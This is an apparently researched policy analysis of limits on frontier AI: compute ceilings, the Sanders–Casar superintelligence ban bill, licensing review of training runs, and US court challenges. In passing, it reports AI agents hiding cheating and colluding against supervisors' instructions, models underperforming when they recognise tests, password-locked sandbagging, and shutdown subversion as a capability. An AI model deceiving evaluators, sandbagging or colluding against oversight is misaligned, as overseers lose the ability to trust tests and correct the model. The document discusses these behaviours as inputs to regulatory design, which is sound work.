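Suppose compute stands in for capability, and the largest training run today used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If compute grew fivefold a year, the largest run would reach about 6 × 10^28 FLOP in three years. If the agreement let compute only double each year, the largest run would reach 4 × 10^27 FLOP in that time, and developers would need about seven years to reach the level they would otherwise have reached in three. The four extra years could be very valuable to people who want to study each generation of models before building the next, but less so to anyone who believes superintelligence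 should never be built, because the rising ceiling would eventually permit it. OpenAI's founders did not hold that belief, and their post argued that stopping superintelligence would itself be risky and difficult.

A growth limit needs a scale on which an increase of, say, 20 per cent is meaningful, and AI research has no such agreed scale. Researchers compare models on sets of test questions, which stop being informative once the best models answer nearly all of them correctly. A company could also comply by holding down its models' scores on the chosen tests while the models improved at everything else.

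The limit would also have to be divided among companies. If every company could advance to the year's maximum, those behind would catch up and the leader would lose its advantage, the main thing it had paid for. If only the leader could advance, the agreement would protect it from competition. This may be why a company can endorse the general idea without naming a number. Three years later, Amodei's call for the industry to coordinate its pace left the same questions open.

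### What the Sanders–Casar bill would ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the most complete American proposal for a ceiling. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. It would permanently ban certain capabilities, temporarily ban large training runs and then introduce a licensing system.

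The permanent ban covers artificial superintelligence. The bill defines this as any AI system that either exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government, according to the sponsors' announcement, reprinted as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A system that was unremarkable at most things but extremely good at hacking or designing viruses might meet the second condition while falling far short of the first. The bill would make it illegal to develop, deploy, acquire or distribute superintelligence, as Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains.

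The bill also restricts systems that fall short of superintelligence but have "precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives as examples the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. This is reasonable, because if nobody can safely build a system to find out whether it is superintelligent, the law has to stop developers earlier, at signs that people can observe.

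Present models already show some of these signs. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating during the Hugging Face attack and told one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. That almost certainly counts as deceiving humans. Almost any capable language model can also produce a convincing lie if a user asks for one. Unless the rules specify a degree of deception, this precursor would cover nearly every chatbot on the market.

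However, the consequences may be milder than the word "ban" suggests. The sponsors say the new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but only the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands. A developer that removed such a capability could presumably keep the model. This part of the bill might therefore work more like a safety condition than a ceiling, and examiners would have to judge whether the model had lost the capability or merely stopped showing it.

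### The pause and the licence

The bill would stop work on advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had made its safety rules. The Standard reports that the House bill generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10^25 operations. The count includes both integer and floating-point operations, so developers could not avoid the limit by switching to integer arithmetic. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, and companies could not deploy any they had not already released.

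While the pause lasted, 10^25 FLOP would therefore be a true ceiling, and a very low one. GPT-4, released in 2023, used about twice as much. Developers could keep selling larger models they had already released, but could not change them. On this wording, a company that found its model giving instructions for a weapon could not retrain it to refuse, and would have to rely on filters around the model or withdraw it.

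The pause has no fixed end date. It would last until the department has its staff and rules, both of which depend on Congress providing money and the president nominating a secretary. A president could shorten the pause by filling the posts quickly and approving undemanding rules, or prolong it by leaving the posts empty.

After the pause, 10^25 would become a trigger threshold. Newspaper accounts disagreed over whether the bill creates a training licence or a release licence, and each was partly right. Tom's Guide describes government authorisation to develop a qualifying model and approval before deployment. Roll Call says companies would submit a plan before development and obtain final approval before release. A duty only to submit a plan would be registration, not a training licence. If the department's rules left it unclear whether a company had to wait for an answer, the first refusal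 would probably go to court.

The bill leaves most of the conditions for approval to the department, with advice from a board of AI experts. The secretary would also adjust the definition of advanced AI every year. If the secretary can lower the threshold as well as raise it, this fixes a defect in the bills that only require testing or reporting, none of which lets officials lower the threshold on their own authority. But the adjustments would only change which systems need approval. The ceiling is the bill's definition of superintelligence, which could be changed only by another act of Congress.

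The penalties are the harshest of any American proposal. Company decision-makers, and individuals acting on their own, could go to prison for up to 20 years if they recklessly broke certain provisions. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative, and companies could forfeit the assets and intellectual property involved. The most severe sanction, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", is a legal action that dissolves the company and cancels its charter, according to MeriTalk. The other bills impose daily fines, which a company might be able to absorb.

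### How the limits compare with existing models

The table applies each compute figure to GPT-4, trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and Grok 4, trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as if their developers were asking to train them under the rule.

| Limit | Trigger or ceiling | GPT-4 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, 10^25 FLOP | Trigger | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |
| Sanders–Casar during the pause, 10^25 operations | Ceiling | Forbidden | Forbidden |
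| Sanders–Casar after the pause, 10^25 operations unless adjusted | Trigger | Needs authorisation | Needs authorisation |
| Example ceiling, 10^26 FLOP | Ceiling | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Aguirre, 10^27 FLOP | Ceiling | Allowed | Allowed |

The capability bans don't fit into a table like this because their effect on existing models depends on what the words mean. The Sanders–Casar definition, for example, became narrower in September. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September, their summary covered systems whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks". By 23 September, a system had to exceed human performance across most domains to be covered.

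The earlier wording arguably covered products already on sale. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable public model, on the day of the announcement. Models of this generation write software, answer medical and legal questions, translate, and solve difficult mathematical problems, often as well as a competent professional. Most people would call that a broad range of domains. The summary also included systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the standard, so a model might have qualified because of what it could do with a little more training or better tools.

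Opponents of that reading would point out that the same models can lose track of long projects and that they make mistakes no competent adult would make. But the definition required only performance across a broad range of tasks, so weakness in some areas would not have been a defence.

The later wording sets the ceiling higher, probably above the models now on sale, but is still vague about which human a system is compared with. A system can exceed the average adult in most intellectual subjects while remaining well behind the best specialist in each. If the standard is the average adult, some current models may be close to the ceiling. The bill's supporters are unlikely to mean that, since they describe superintelligence as something companies have yet to build, but a prosecutor seeking a 20-year sentence would need firmer evidence of the intended standard.

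If a product already on the market met the definition, the department could have it switched off, because the ban also covers deployment and distribution. That very large decision would depend on a contested comparison with human ability, and officials would feel great pressure to find that the product fell short. The ceiling would rise a little each time they declined to ban a popular model.

Testing for the second part of the definition is harder still, because examiners can't let a system try to overthrow a government. They would have to test the skills that such an attempt might need, such as hacking, persuasion and operating without help, and then estimate what the system could achieve by combining them. Reasonable experts will disagree about that estimate, quite possibly by a wide margin.

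The best reason to prefer a compute limit, even though it measures the wrong thing, is that it avoids these arguments over definitions. The Sanders–Casar bill sets a compute figure during the pause but does not keep it as a ceiling afterwards. A stricter version would have kept a compute limit alongside the capability ban, so that the agency could refuse a training run for exceeding the limit while experts still debated the definition.

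### Support, opposition and prospects

The sponsors present their bill partly as a way of holding AI companies to their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as each saying they would stop or pause development if their models outgrew their safeguards. The bill would no longer leave the companies to judge when that point had come, as their promises did.

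Some of the companies' employees support it. The Los Angeles Times names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Cerón Uribe said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Scholz, who said he was not speaking for his employer, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. Their support shows that some people close to the technology take the danger seriously, but not how many of their colleagues agree.

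Some people who worry about superintelligence do not back the ban. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary". He had earlier called for an enforceable and verifiable agreement between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

The main objection also concerns China. Critics argue that if the United States paused and China did not, Chinese developers would catch up or take the lead, and the world would face the same danger with less American influence over it. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill directs the government to seek an agreement, but the pause would not depend on reaching one. Sanders compares the task to Ronald Reagan's negotiation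 of a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. Reagan did not stop building missiles before the talks began, which weakens the comparison. However, a country that has already accepted a limit can more credibly ask others to accept it.

President Trump opposes this approach. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release.

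Both versions of the bill went to committees in a Republican-controlled Congress, and they will lapse if Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027. Sanders and Casar said in September that the bill should be a top priority for Democrats if they won both chambers in the November elections. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the party's agenda from the first day.

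Even a Democratic Congress would have to start again with a new bill, which Trump could veto until his term ends in January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so some Republicans would have to support the bill. That is conceivable, since former White House adviser Steve Bannon has appeared at the same AI conference as Sanders. But many Democrats may prefer something closer to the FRONTIER Act, which already has sponsors from both parties and would not cap capability.

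## How a training run would be measured, declared and reviewed

The United States has no agency that reviews training runs, but *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) describes in some detail how one might operate. It adapts the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) procedure for certifying new types of aircraft, and gives the work to a hypothetical Federal AI Administration. Any company planning a run above 10^26 FLOP would have to apply for a licence. The licence would be conditional, but an agency enforcing a ceiling would need much the same documents, inspections and tests, so the scheme is a good guide to where in the process a ceiling would fit and what evidence it would depend on.

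Suppose a company wants to train a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days.

### From consultation to permission

The company first talks informally with the agency about which features of the planned model it could later show to be safe, and when it hopes to release the model. This stage ends when the company reports how much compute it intends to use. Projects below the compute threshold normally need no further review, although the agency could keep reviewing one that fell slightly short or used an unfamiliar design. Salvador expects the compute report to spare officials from reviewing most projects. The agency knows very little about the model at this stage, but it can still prevent any harm from it because training hasn't started.

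The company then asks a board of officials and independent machine-learning experts for permission to train. Its application describes the model's design, training data and intended use, and gives a timetable of how many operations each stage of training will take. It names the data centres and explains how they will keep thieves out. It also sets out safety measures, which must be in place before training starts and must leave a margin in case the model is more capable than expected.

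The hardest part to write would be a set of forecasts of how well the model will perform at various checkpoints, which are copies saved during training that can be tested. The company would have to give a range of tolerance for each forecast and defend the forecasts with scaling laws and results from earlier models. The board could inspect the company's sites and demand more information. It would probably refuse permission if it were not satisfied that the forecasts were reasonable.

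Salvador argues that companies would have good reason to forecast a model's capability accurately, because overestimating it would mean paying for unnecessary security and underestimating it would risk a forced pause. A ceiling on capability would weaken this incentive. A company would be refused a licence if its forecast exceeded the ceiling, so it might submit one just below and accept the risk of a later pause in order to start training. The agency would have to treat such forecasts with suspicion, and probably make its own.

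Anderljung and colleagues suggest that frontier developers avoid large jumps in capability between one generation of models and the next, one of several stricter practices that they say need further development. An agency could apply this idea by comparing a proposed run with the company's last one. It might allow a run three times larger but refuse one fifty times larger. This would slow the growth of capabilities without capping it, because a company could still reach any level by taking enough small steps.

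If the board approves, it issues an authorisation that fixes the model's design, the timetable, the total compute and the data centres. A compute ceiling would be simplest to apply at this stage, because the board could refuse any application whose declared total exceeded the ceiling without having to judge the rest of it.

### From the first checkpoint to release

Once training begins, inspectors check that the run matches the authorisation, and the company tests the model at each checkpoint. If the results fall outside the predicted range, the company has to revise its later predictions and may have to tighten security. The board can also pause the run. Salvador's example is a model that matches the best existing systems a third of the way through training and seems likely to improve much more. The board could also pause a run if the new forecasts would probably not have earned permission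 originally.

During the same months, the company and the agency agree on what the company must prove before release. Aviation rules show how exact such requirements can be. A two-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent from a height of 400 feet, and its emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The Airbus A380 had to meet 32 special conditions on top of the standard rules. Nobody can yet write a comparable list for a frontier model. Salvador counts this among the most serious obstacles to the scheme, along with the difficulty of finding tests that reliably show whether a model meets each requirement.

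After training, the company would run the agreed tests and the agency would check the results. The agency would have full access to the model, including its weights, and could repeat a sample of the tests without revealing which ones. Companies have cheated regulators before. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions in the laboratory but not on the road. A dishonest AI developer might be harder to catch, because it can train a model to imitate a weaker one unless the user supplies a password.

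A company whose model fails a requirement can offer more evidence, alter the model or ask to release it more narrowly. Anderljung and colleagues describe a similar range of outcomes, from unrestricted release, through release with extra safeguards, to no release. The agency can keep the model off the market at this stage and can suspend or withdraw its approval after release, but it can't undo the training. Salvador also rates unapproved deployment, including secret use inside the company, as a deep problem that needs much more work.

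### Working out the compute

The figure the company declares is the product of four numbers:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that the run achieves in practice. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and some break down. Suppose each of the company's chips has a rated speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and utilisation is 40 per cent. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, so:

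100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The chips together perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second, so the run passes 10^26 FLOP after about 29 days. Reaching 10^27 FLOP would take about 289 days unless the company used more chips.

Inspectors can count the chips and check how long the run lasted, but utilisation depends on the company's software and is harder to verify from outside. At 30 per cent utilisation the same run would total 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and at 50 per cent 3.9 × 10^26, so a company close to a ceiling would have an incentive to understate it. A chip's rated speed also depends on the number format. Many AI chips perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the application has to specify which format the company will use.

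The agency can check the answer a second way. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word in the training text). A model with 2 trillion weights, trained on 26 trillion tokens, would need 6 × (2 × 10^12) × (2.6 × 10^13), or about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. For models that use only some of their weights for each token, the rule counts only those weights. If the two estimates were far apart, the board would have good reason to ask for the company's calculations.

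### What the count may miss

The calculation covers one continuous run, but developers do a growing share of their training afterwards. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make success more likely. Much of the compute goes into producing the attempts, and because the weights don't change during that step, a company might argue that it is use of the model and not training.

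That argument would probably fail under the FRONTIER Act, because the U.S. House text explicitly counts reinforcement learning. A main run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP followed by 4 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning would total 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and exceed the threshold, although neither stage would do so alone.

The same clause seems to carry a model's compute count over from one developer to the next, because it covers changes that a developer makes to a "preceding foundation model". On a literal reading, a small firm that slightly modified a freely available model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would have made a frontier model of its own. This is tolerable in a law that mostly requires reports, but a licensing agency that read its statute this way could face thousands of applications for trivial changes. It would need to exempt modifications below a minimum size, set low enough that companies could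 not exceed a ceiling through a series of small modifications.

The European Union's AI Act also counts cumulatively, and its preamble mentions the generation of synthetic data (computer-generated training examples). The House version of the Sanders–Casar bill avoids the issue by banning all fine-tuning of large models during its pause.

Compute is harder to count when a developer uses a large model's outputs to train a small one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute. At the same ratio, a company could distil a model that took 10^27 FLOP into one that took 3 × 10^25. The FRONTIER Act does not mention the teacher's compute in its rules for counting. A law could include it, but then almost any small model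 trained on a leading chatbot's answers would exceed the threshold. Licensing the teacher would be simpler, provided it had not already gone on sale or been trained abroad.

None of these definitions counts the compute a model uses to answer questions. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says this could undermine a limit on training, because a model that runs for longer can solve harder problems. If longer runs made lawfully trained models dangerous, governments might have to monitor how models are used as well as how they are trained. Barnett adds that such runs may need so much compute that only large data centres could supply it. A licensing agency would already be monitoring those data centres.

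### Why compute is only a proxy for capability

Even an exact count of training compute would leave the agency unsure what a model could do. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, so a compute limit would treat the two models the same. Yet Epoch AI points out that gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions.

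At any one time, companies also differ in the compute they need to reach the same capability, by a factor of up to 61 according to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026). If the most efficient company could reach a dangerous capability with 10^27 FLOP, the least efficient might need 6 × 10^28. A compute ceiling low enough to stop the first would hold the second far below that capability, which is wasteful and which the second company's managers would call unfair.

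The same research offers some support for compute ceilings, since it attributes most progress at the frontier to growth in training compute. Over the period it covers, shared improvements in algorithms raised efficiency by a factor of only 7.5, while compute at the frontier grew by a factor of almost 5,000. Below the frontier, however, the compute needed to reach modest capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000. A compute ceiling might therefore be fairly effective at slowing the most advanced companies but do little to stop others from catching up.

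Anderljung and colleagues treat compute as a first way to find models that deserve attention, and say the definition should later include data and algorithms. They exclude narrow models, which they would regulate separately. A narrow model, such as one built to find toxic molecules, may be dangerous even if it is trained with a tiny fraction of the compute used for frontier models, and a cap on general capability would miss it too.

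### How fast a ceiling would have to fall

The faster algorithms improve, the faster a ceiling in FLOP has to fall to hold capability constant. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a ceiling that starts at C has to fall to C/g^t after t years. With g = 3, a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP must fall to 3.3 × 10^26 after one year and 1.1 × 10^26 after two. The 90-day run described above would be just within the ceiling after one year, but almost three times the ceiling after two.

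The estimate of a threefold gain in efficiency each year comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which analysed 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimated a gain of about three times a year, by tracking the price of running open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives that second estimate a 90 per cent interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for one set of graduate-level science questions. However, the cost of running a model need not fall at the same rate as the cost of training one.

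Recent estimates based on training compute tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of six, with a range of 1 to 50. Epoch AI's newer essay gives a best guess of ten once post-training is included, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. The headline figure in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is a weighted average, with weights based on the author's own judgement.

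| Yearly efficiency gain | Source | A 10^27 FLOP ceiling after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | *The Price of Progress* | 3.3 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.7 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI, best guess | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 60 times | MIRI, high estimate | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^23 |

At a rate of tenfold a year, the ceiling would fall within two years to half the compute used to train GPT-4. At sixtyfold, a company could by then reach the ceiling by running about 90 of the chips in the example for 90 days. An agency set up to supervise a few enormous data centres would then have to supervise university departments as well.

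Across the published estimates, the error bars run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. The estimates vary so much partly because companies rarely publish their training compute and the tests researchers use to compare models soon become too easy. Epoch AI also notes that some methods assume every developer's algorithms and data are equally good at any given time, which is plainly false.

It's also unclear whether past efficiency gains would continue under a ceiling. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older and newer model designs and found that the newer designs' advantage grows with the size of the run. Epoch AI reports that in this comparison a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. So some of what looks like steady invention may come from using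 a few good ideas in ever larger runs. If so, a ceiling on compute would also slow efficiency gains, and would not need to fall so quickly. However, the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, a billionth of the example ceiling.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme model in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them, so capability stops rising soon after compute does. It also suggests that the same evidence could arise because researchers expected large runs and favoured algorithms that suit them. Under a lasting limit, they might work on getting more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do. Nobody can tell which explanation is right from a period without a ceiling, and an agency would probably have to set its first ceiling before it knew.

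The agency would also come under pressure to raise the threshold when it should be lowering it. Cheaper chips bring more companies over a fixed threshold and add to the agency's work, which is a reason to raise it, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it because they produce the same capabilities with less compute. Salvador repeats a 2024 forecast that training a model with the capabilities of a 10^26 FLOP run, which then cost more than $150 million, would cost only $1 million by 2028. Salvador would let the agency move the threshold in either direction. The FRONTIER Act requires officials to review its threshold at least every two years and to consider algorithmic efficiency when they do, but it allows them only to raise it. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a run at a fixed threshold could, after two years, match the capabilities that would have taken nine times as much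 compute at the start.

A ceiling could instead fall by a set factor every year unless the agency found good reason to change the schedule. That would remove some of the pressure, though not the uncertainty about the factor. Barnett would address the cause by restricting research that makes general-purpose AI more efficient. He thinks some restriction of this kind would be necessary to restrain progress for more than a few months, and suggests regular interviews with researchers about their work. This is much more intrusive than licensing a few training runs, and many people who could accept a compute ceiling would reject it.

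### Testing during training instead

An agency could cap capability directly by authorising a run, testing its checkpoints, and stopping it if the model reached a forbidden level. This would catch a developer that got unusual ability out of modest compute, and it would let a large but harmless run continue. To keep the cost down, Salvador suggests running cheap tests very often, longer ones less often, and the full set at regular intervals.

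A checkpoint has to exist before anyone can test it. In one week, the company in the example adds 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to its model, more than the estimated total for GPT-4, so the model could change a good deal between weekly tests. If testers found a forbidden capability on day 60, the company would already have done two-thirds of the computation and would hold the weights of a forbidden model. The company would also want quick tests, because if the run costs $500 million, each day of idle chips wastes more than $5 million.

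Stopping the run at that point might not be enough. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. He argues that once other governments know such a model exists, they may be unable to confirm that its owner has deleted every copy. He concludes that preventing the training of dangerous models would be far easier than containing them.

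Early tests are less informative because reinforcement learning usually comes after the main run, so a checkpoint from day 30 has had none of it. Salvador recommends that testers give the checkpoint some quick extra training to bring out abilities it might later show. But they can't be sure of matching what the developer's staff will achieve with several more months and far more compute.

The results may also be wrong, because a model that recognises a test may perform below its ability. Bengio and colleagues found that models now recognise tests more often. A score that is too low is the dangerous error for a capability ceiling, and the company also wants a low score. Full access to the weights would help the agency, since its staff could train the model directly on the test tasks and see whether its performance suddenly improved. But such a test can only reveal abilities that somebody has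 thought to look for.

Tests of dangerous abilities carry risks of their own, as the Hugging Face attack showed. An agency that ordered such tests on a half-trained model would have to make sure the test environment was secure before it knew what the model could do. The law would also have to give the results some weight. The U.S. House bill's definition of a critical safety incident excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to provoke it. This makes sense for reporting, because developers might otherwise avoid running such evaluations. A capability ceiling would need the opposite rule, because the agency would find most violations through evaluations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

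A licence could limit both compute and capability. The agency would refuse any run above a compute ceiling, even if the company forecast modest capabilities, and would stop any permitted run whose checkpoints showed a forbidden capability. If the tests missed such a capability, the compute ceiling would still restrict how far the model could develop, which would reduce the harm. The ceiling would have to be low enough that a model that wrongly passed the tests would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Estimates of yearly efficiency gains range from threefold to sixtyfold, so officials would have to rely heavily on guesswork to set the ceiling.

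## Whether an agency could refuse a run above the ceiling

An agency that knows the size of a planned training run still needs the legal power to refuse it, and the refusal must survive in court. In the United States, both depend mainly on how Congress words the licensing statute. Most American proposals for licensing developers would have the agency apply a list of safety conditions, which is the weakest basis for refusing a careful company.

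### One application under three statutes

Suppose a leading company applies to train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the government wants no run to exceed 10^26. The company guards its data centres well, tests its models thoroughly and has made honest forecasts. Officials object only to the size of the run and can't point to any particular danger in the plan.

Under a conditions statute, the agency must license every applicant that meets the statute's requirements. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024), a policy analyst at RAND, describes likely requirements: protection against theft, regular tests during training, and monitoring after release. He also suggests that a data centre, a training run and a release might each need a separate licence. That would give the agency three chances to refuse, but each time it would be examining the company's precautions, which are good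 in this case. To refuse, the agency would have to prove that the company fails a requirement, and none of the requirements limits the size of the run. If it refused anyway, a court could order it to issue the licence.

In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how AI regulation would fare in American courts, Mark and Scher (2025) advise regulators to specify what entitlement a developer has to build a model and when it begins. A company that has met every condition in a statute has a strong claim to such an entitlement, and the Constitution would then require officials to follow a fair procedure before taking the entitlement away.

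Under a public-interest statute, the agency may refuse any run it finds contrary to the public interest. It can now consider size, but it must support a finding about this particular run with evidence. The company would submit evidence about its security and the medical research the model might speed up. It would also point out that xAI used more compute than this to train Grok 4, and that no catastrophe followed. Officials might reply that every advance in capability brings the world closer to systems nobody can control, whichever company makes it. That is a serious argument, but they would have to make it again for the next applicant, which might offer greater benefits and even better security.

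Under a ceiling statute, Congress forbids the agency to license any run above 10^26 FLOP. The agency only has to establish how much compute the run would use, which the company has already stated on its application form. Refusal becomes routine because the official doesn't have to judge the company or predict what the model will do. Any dispute would be about the compute count or whether Congress had the power to pass the law.

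Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) would probably object to a rule this rigid. In *From Principles to Rules*, they recommend that regulation of frontier AI start mainly with broad principles and become more specific over time, since the risks are poorly understood and many safety practices are new. They write that specific rules are easier to enforce but quickly go out of date. Their recommendation is about safety practices, where flexibility lets a regulator recognise a better method when a company finds one, but flexibility in a cap mostly lets applicants argue for an exception.

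The warning about outdated rules does apply to a cap, since a ceiling in FLOP has to fall as algorithms improve. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends that any compute threshold come with a way to update it. If Congress lets the agency lower the number, companies can challenge each reduction in court. Congress could avoid this by writing yearly reductions into the statute, but it would have to guess how large they should be.

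### Clear authority from Congress

A company that sued over a refusal would probably first argue that the agency lacked authority. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to hold that an old provision of the Clean Air Act did not let the Environmental Protection Agency push electricity generation away from coal.

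This makes it very unlikely that a president could create a training licence under existing law. The Institute for Law & AI's memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* identifies several laws that might support parts of an oversight regime, including the Defense Production Act and the export regulations. It concludes that a robust regime for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation. Mark and Scher reach the same conclusion about approval regulation.

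The doctrine could also cause trouble under a new statute with vague wording. If the agency relied on "the public interest" to stop all growth in training runs, the company would argue that Congress had set up the agency to review the safety of individual projects, not to halt an industry's progress. The agency could fairly reply that Congress has used this broad standard before and courts have accepted it, as the Supreme Court did in 1943 when it upheld the Federal Communications Commission's power to regulate broadcasters in the public interest. But deciding who may use a radio frequency is a much smaller power than deciding how capable AI may become, and some judges would want the statute to grant the larger power explicitly. Congress could do so by listing limits on capability among the statute's purposes. A ceiling statute largely avoids the problem, since Congress has already made the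 major decision.

### How judges would review the decision

Until 2024, federal courts usually accepted the responsible agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still find an agency's view persuasive.

Even a statute that sets a ceiling can be unclear about which compute counts towards it. Suppose the company reduces its application to 9 × 10^25 FLOP but plans to use another 4 × 10^25 to generate training data with an older model. The agency thinks both figures count and the company thinks only the first does. Before *Loper Bright* in 2024, the agency would probably have won if the law was unclear. Now the judge would choose the better reading, which might be the company's. Congress can reduce this risk by defining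 training compute in detail or by expressly giving the agency power to define it. *Loper Bright* allows such delegation, and a court would then check that the agency had stayed within its powers and reasoned sensibly.

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires courts to set aside arbitrary decisions, so an agency must consider the relevant evidence and explain how it led to the result. A refusal under a public-interest statute would be most open to challenge on this ground. The company would argue that officials had no evidence about this particular model, gave too little weight to its benefits, and treated the company worse than a competitor that had already trained a larger one.

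The agency would answer that nobody can have direct evidence about a model that doesn't exist, and that waiting for it would defeat the purpose of a licence. It could cite *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), where the Supreme Court said that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. *Loper Bright* concerned the meaning of statutes and left this deference on scientific questions in place. A carefully explained first refusal might well survive review. A long series of refusals would be harder to defend, because any exception for one company would help others show that the agency was inconsistent.

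Winning in court would not usually get a company a licence, because judges normally send a flawed decision back to the agency, which can refuse again for better reasons. Meanwhile the run remains illegal unless a judge orders otherwise, so the agency benefits from delay under all three statutes. In a fast-moving industry, a year of litigation could be almost as bad for the company as a final refusal.

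Delay can also work against the agency. Mark and Scher see rulemaking procedures as the largest obstacle to approval regulation because these may be too slow for AI. To change most binding rules, an agency has to publish a draft, invite comments and respond to the important ones. A ceiling that needed lowering would stay where it was in the meantime.

### Whether training a model is protected speech

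A company could also claim that the statute itself violates the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to abridge freedom of speech. Clear drafting would not entirely remove this objection, and a statute that sets a ceiling may be more vulnerable to it than one that lists conditions.

A 1990s dispute over encryption gives the claim some support. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project, challenged a rule requiring him to get a licence before sharing it. A federal court in California agreed that his source code was speech. On appeal, the judges distinguished source code, which people read, from object code, which only instructs a machine. The case never reached the Supreme Court, and its rulings don't bind other courts.

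Mark and Scher conclude from this and later cases that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in training, because engineers write, read and discuss them. They think it probably doesn't protect a model's weights, which nobody uses to express ideas to another person. They also expect courts to protect much of the text that people produce with models, as the users' own speech.

The company's best argument is that if people speak through a model, a limit on building models restricts their speech in advance, much as a limit on printing presses would. The Supreme Court protected the materials of speech in 1983, when it struck down Minnesota's special tax on the ink and paper used by newspapers. The company could add that a model's ability to express things can't be separated from its other functions, so the government can't claim to be regulating only a machine.

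The government's best reply is that a ceiling limits arithmetic operations regardless of what the model will say. Courts judge such content-neutral rules by a milder test, intermediate scrutiny, under which a rule must be substantially related to an important government interest and leave people other ways to communicate. Here the company could still train a model with 10^26 FLOP, publish its research and use every model it already has. Mark and Scher also cite cases in which courts upheld controls on what software does, including a prosecution for exporting software that simulated nuclear reactions and restrictions on files for making untraceable guns.

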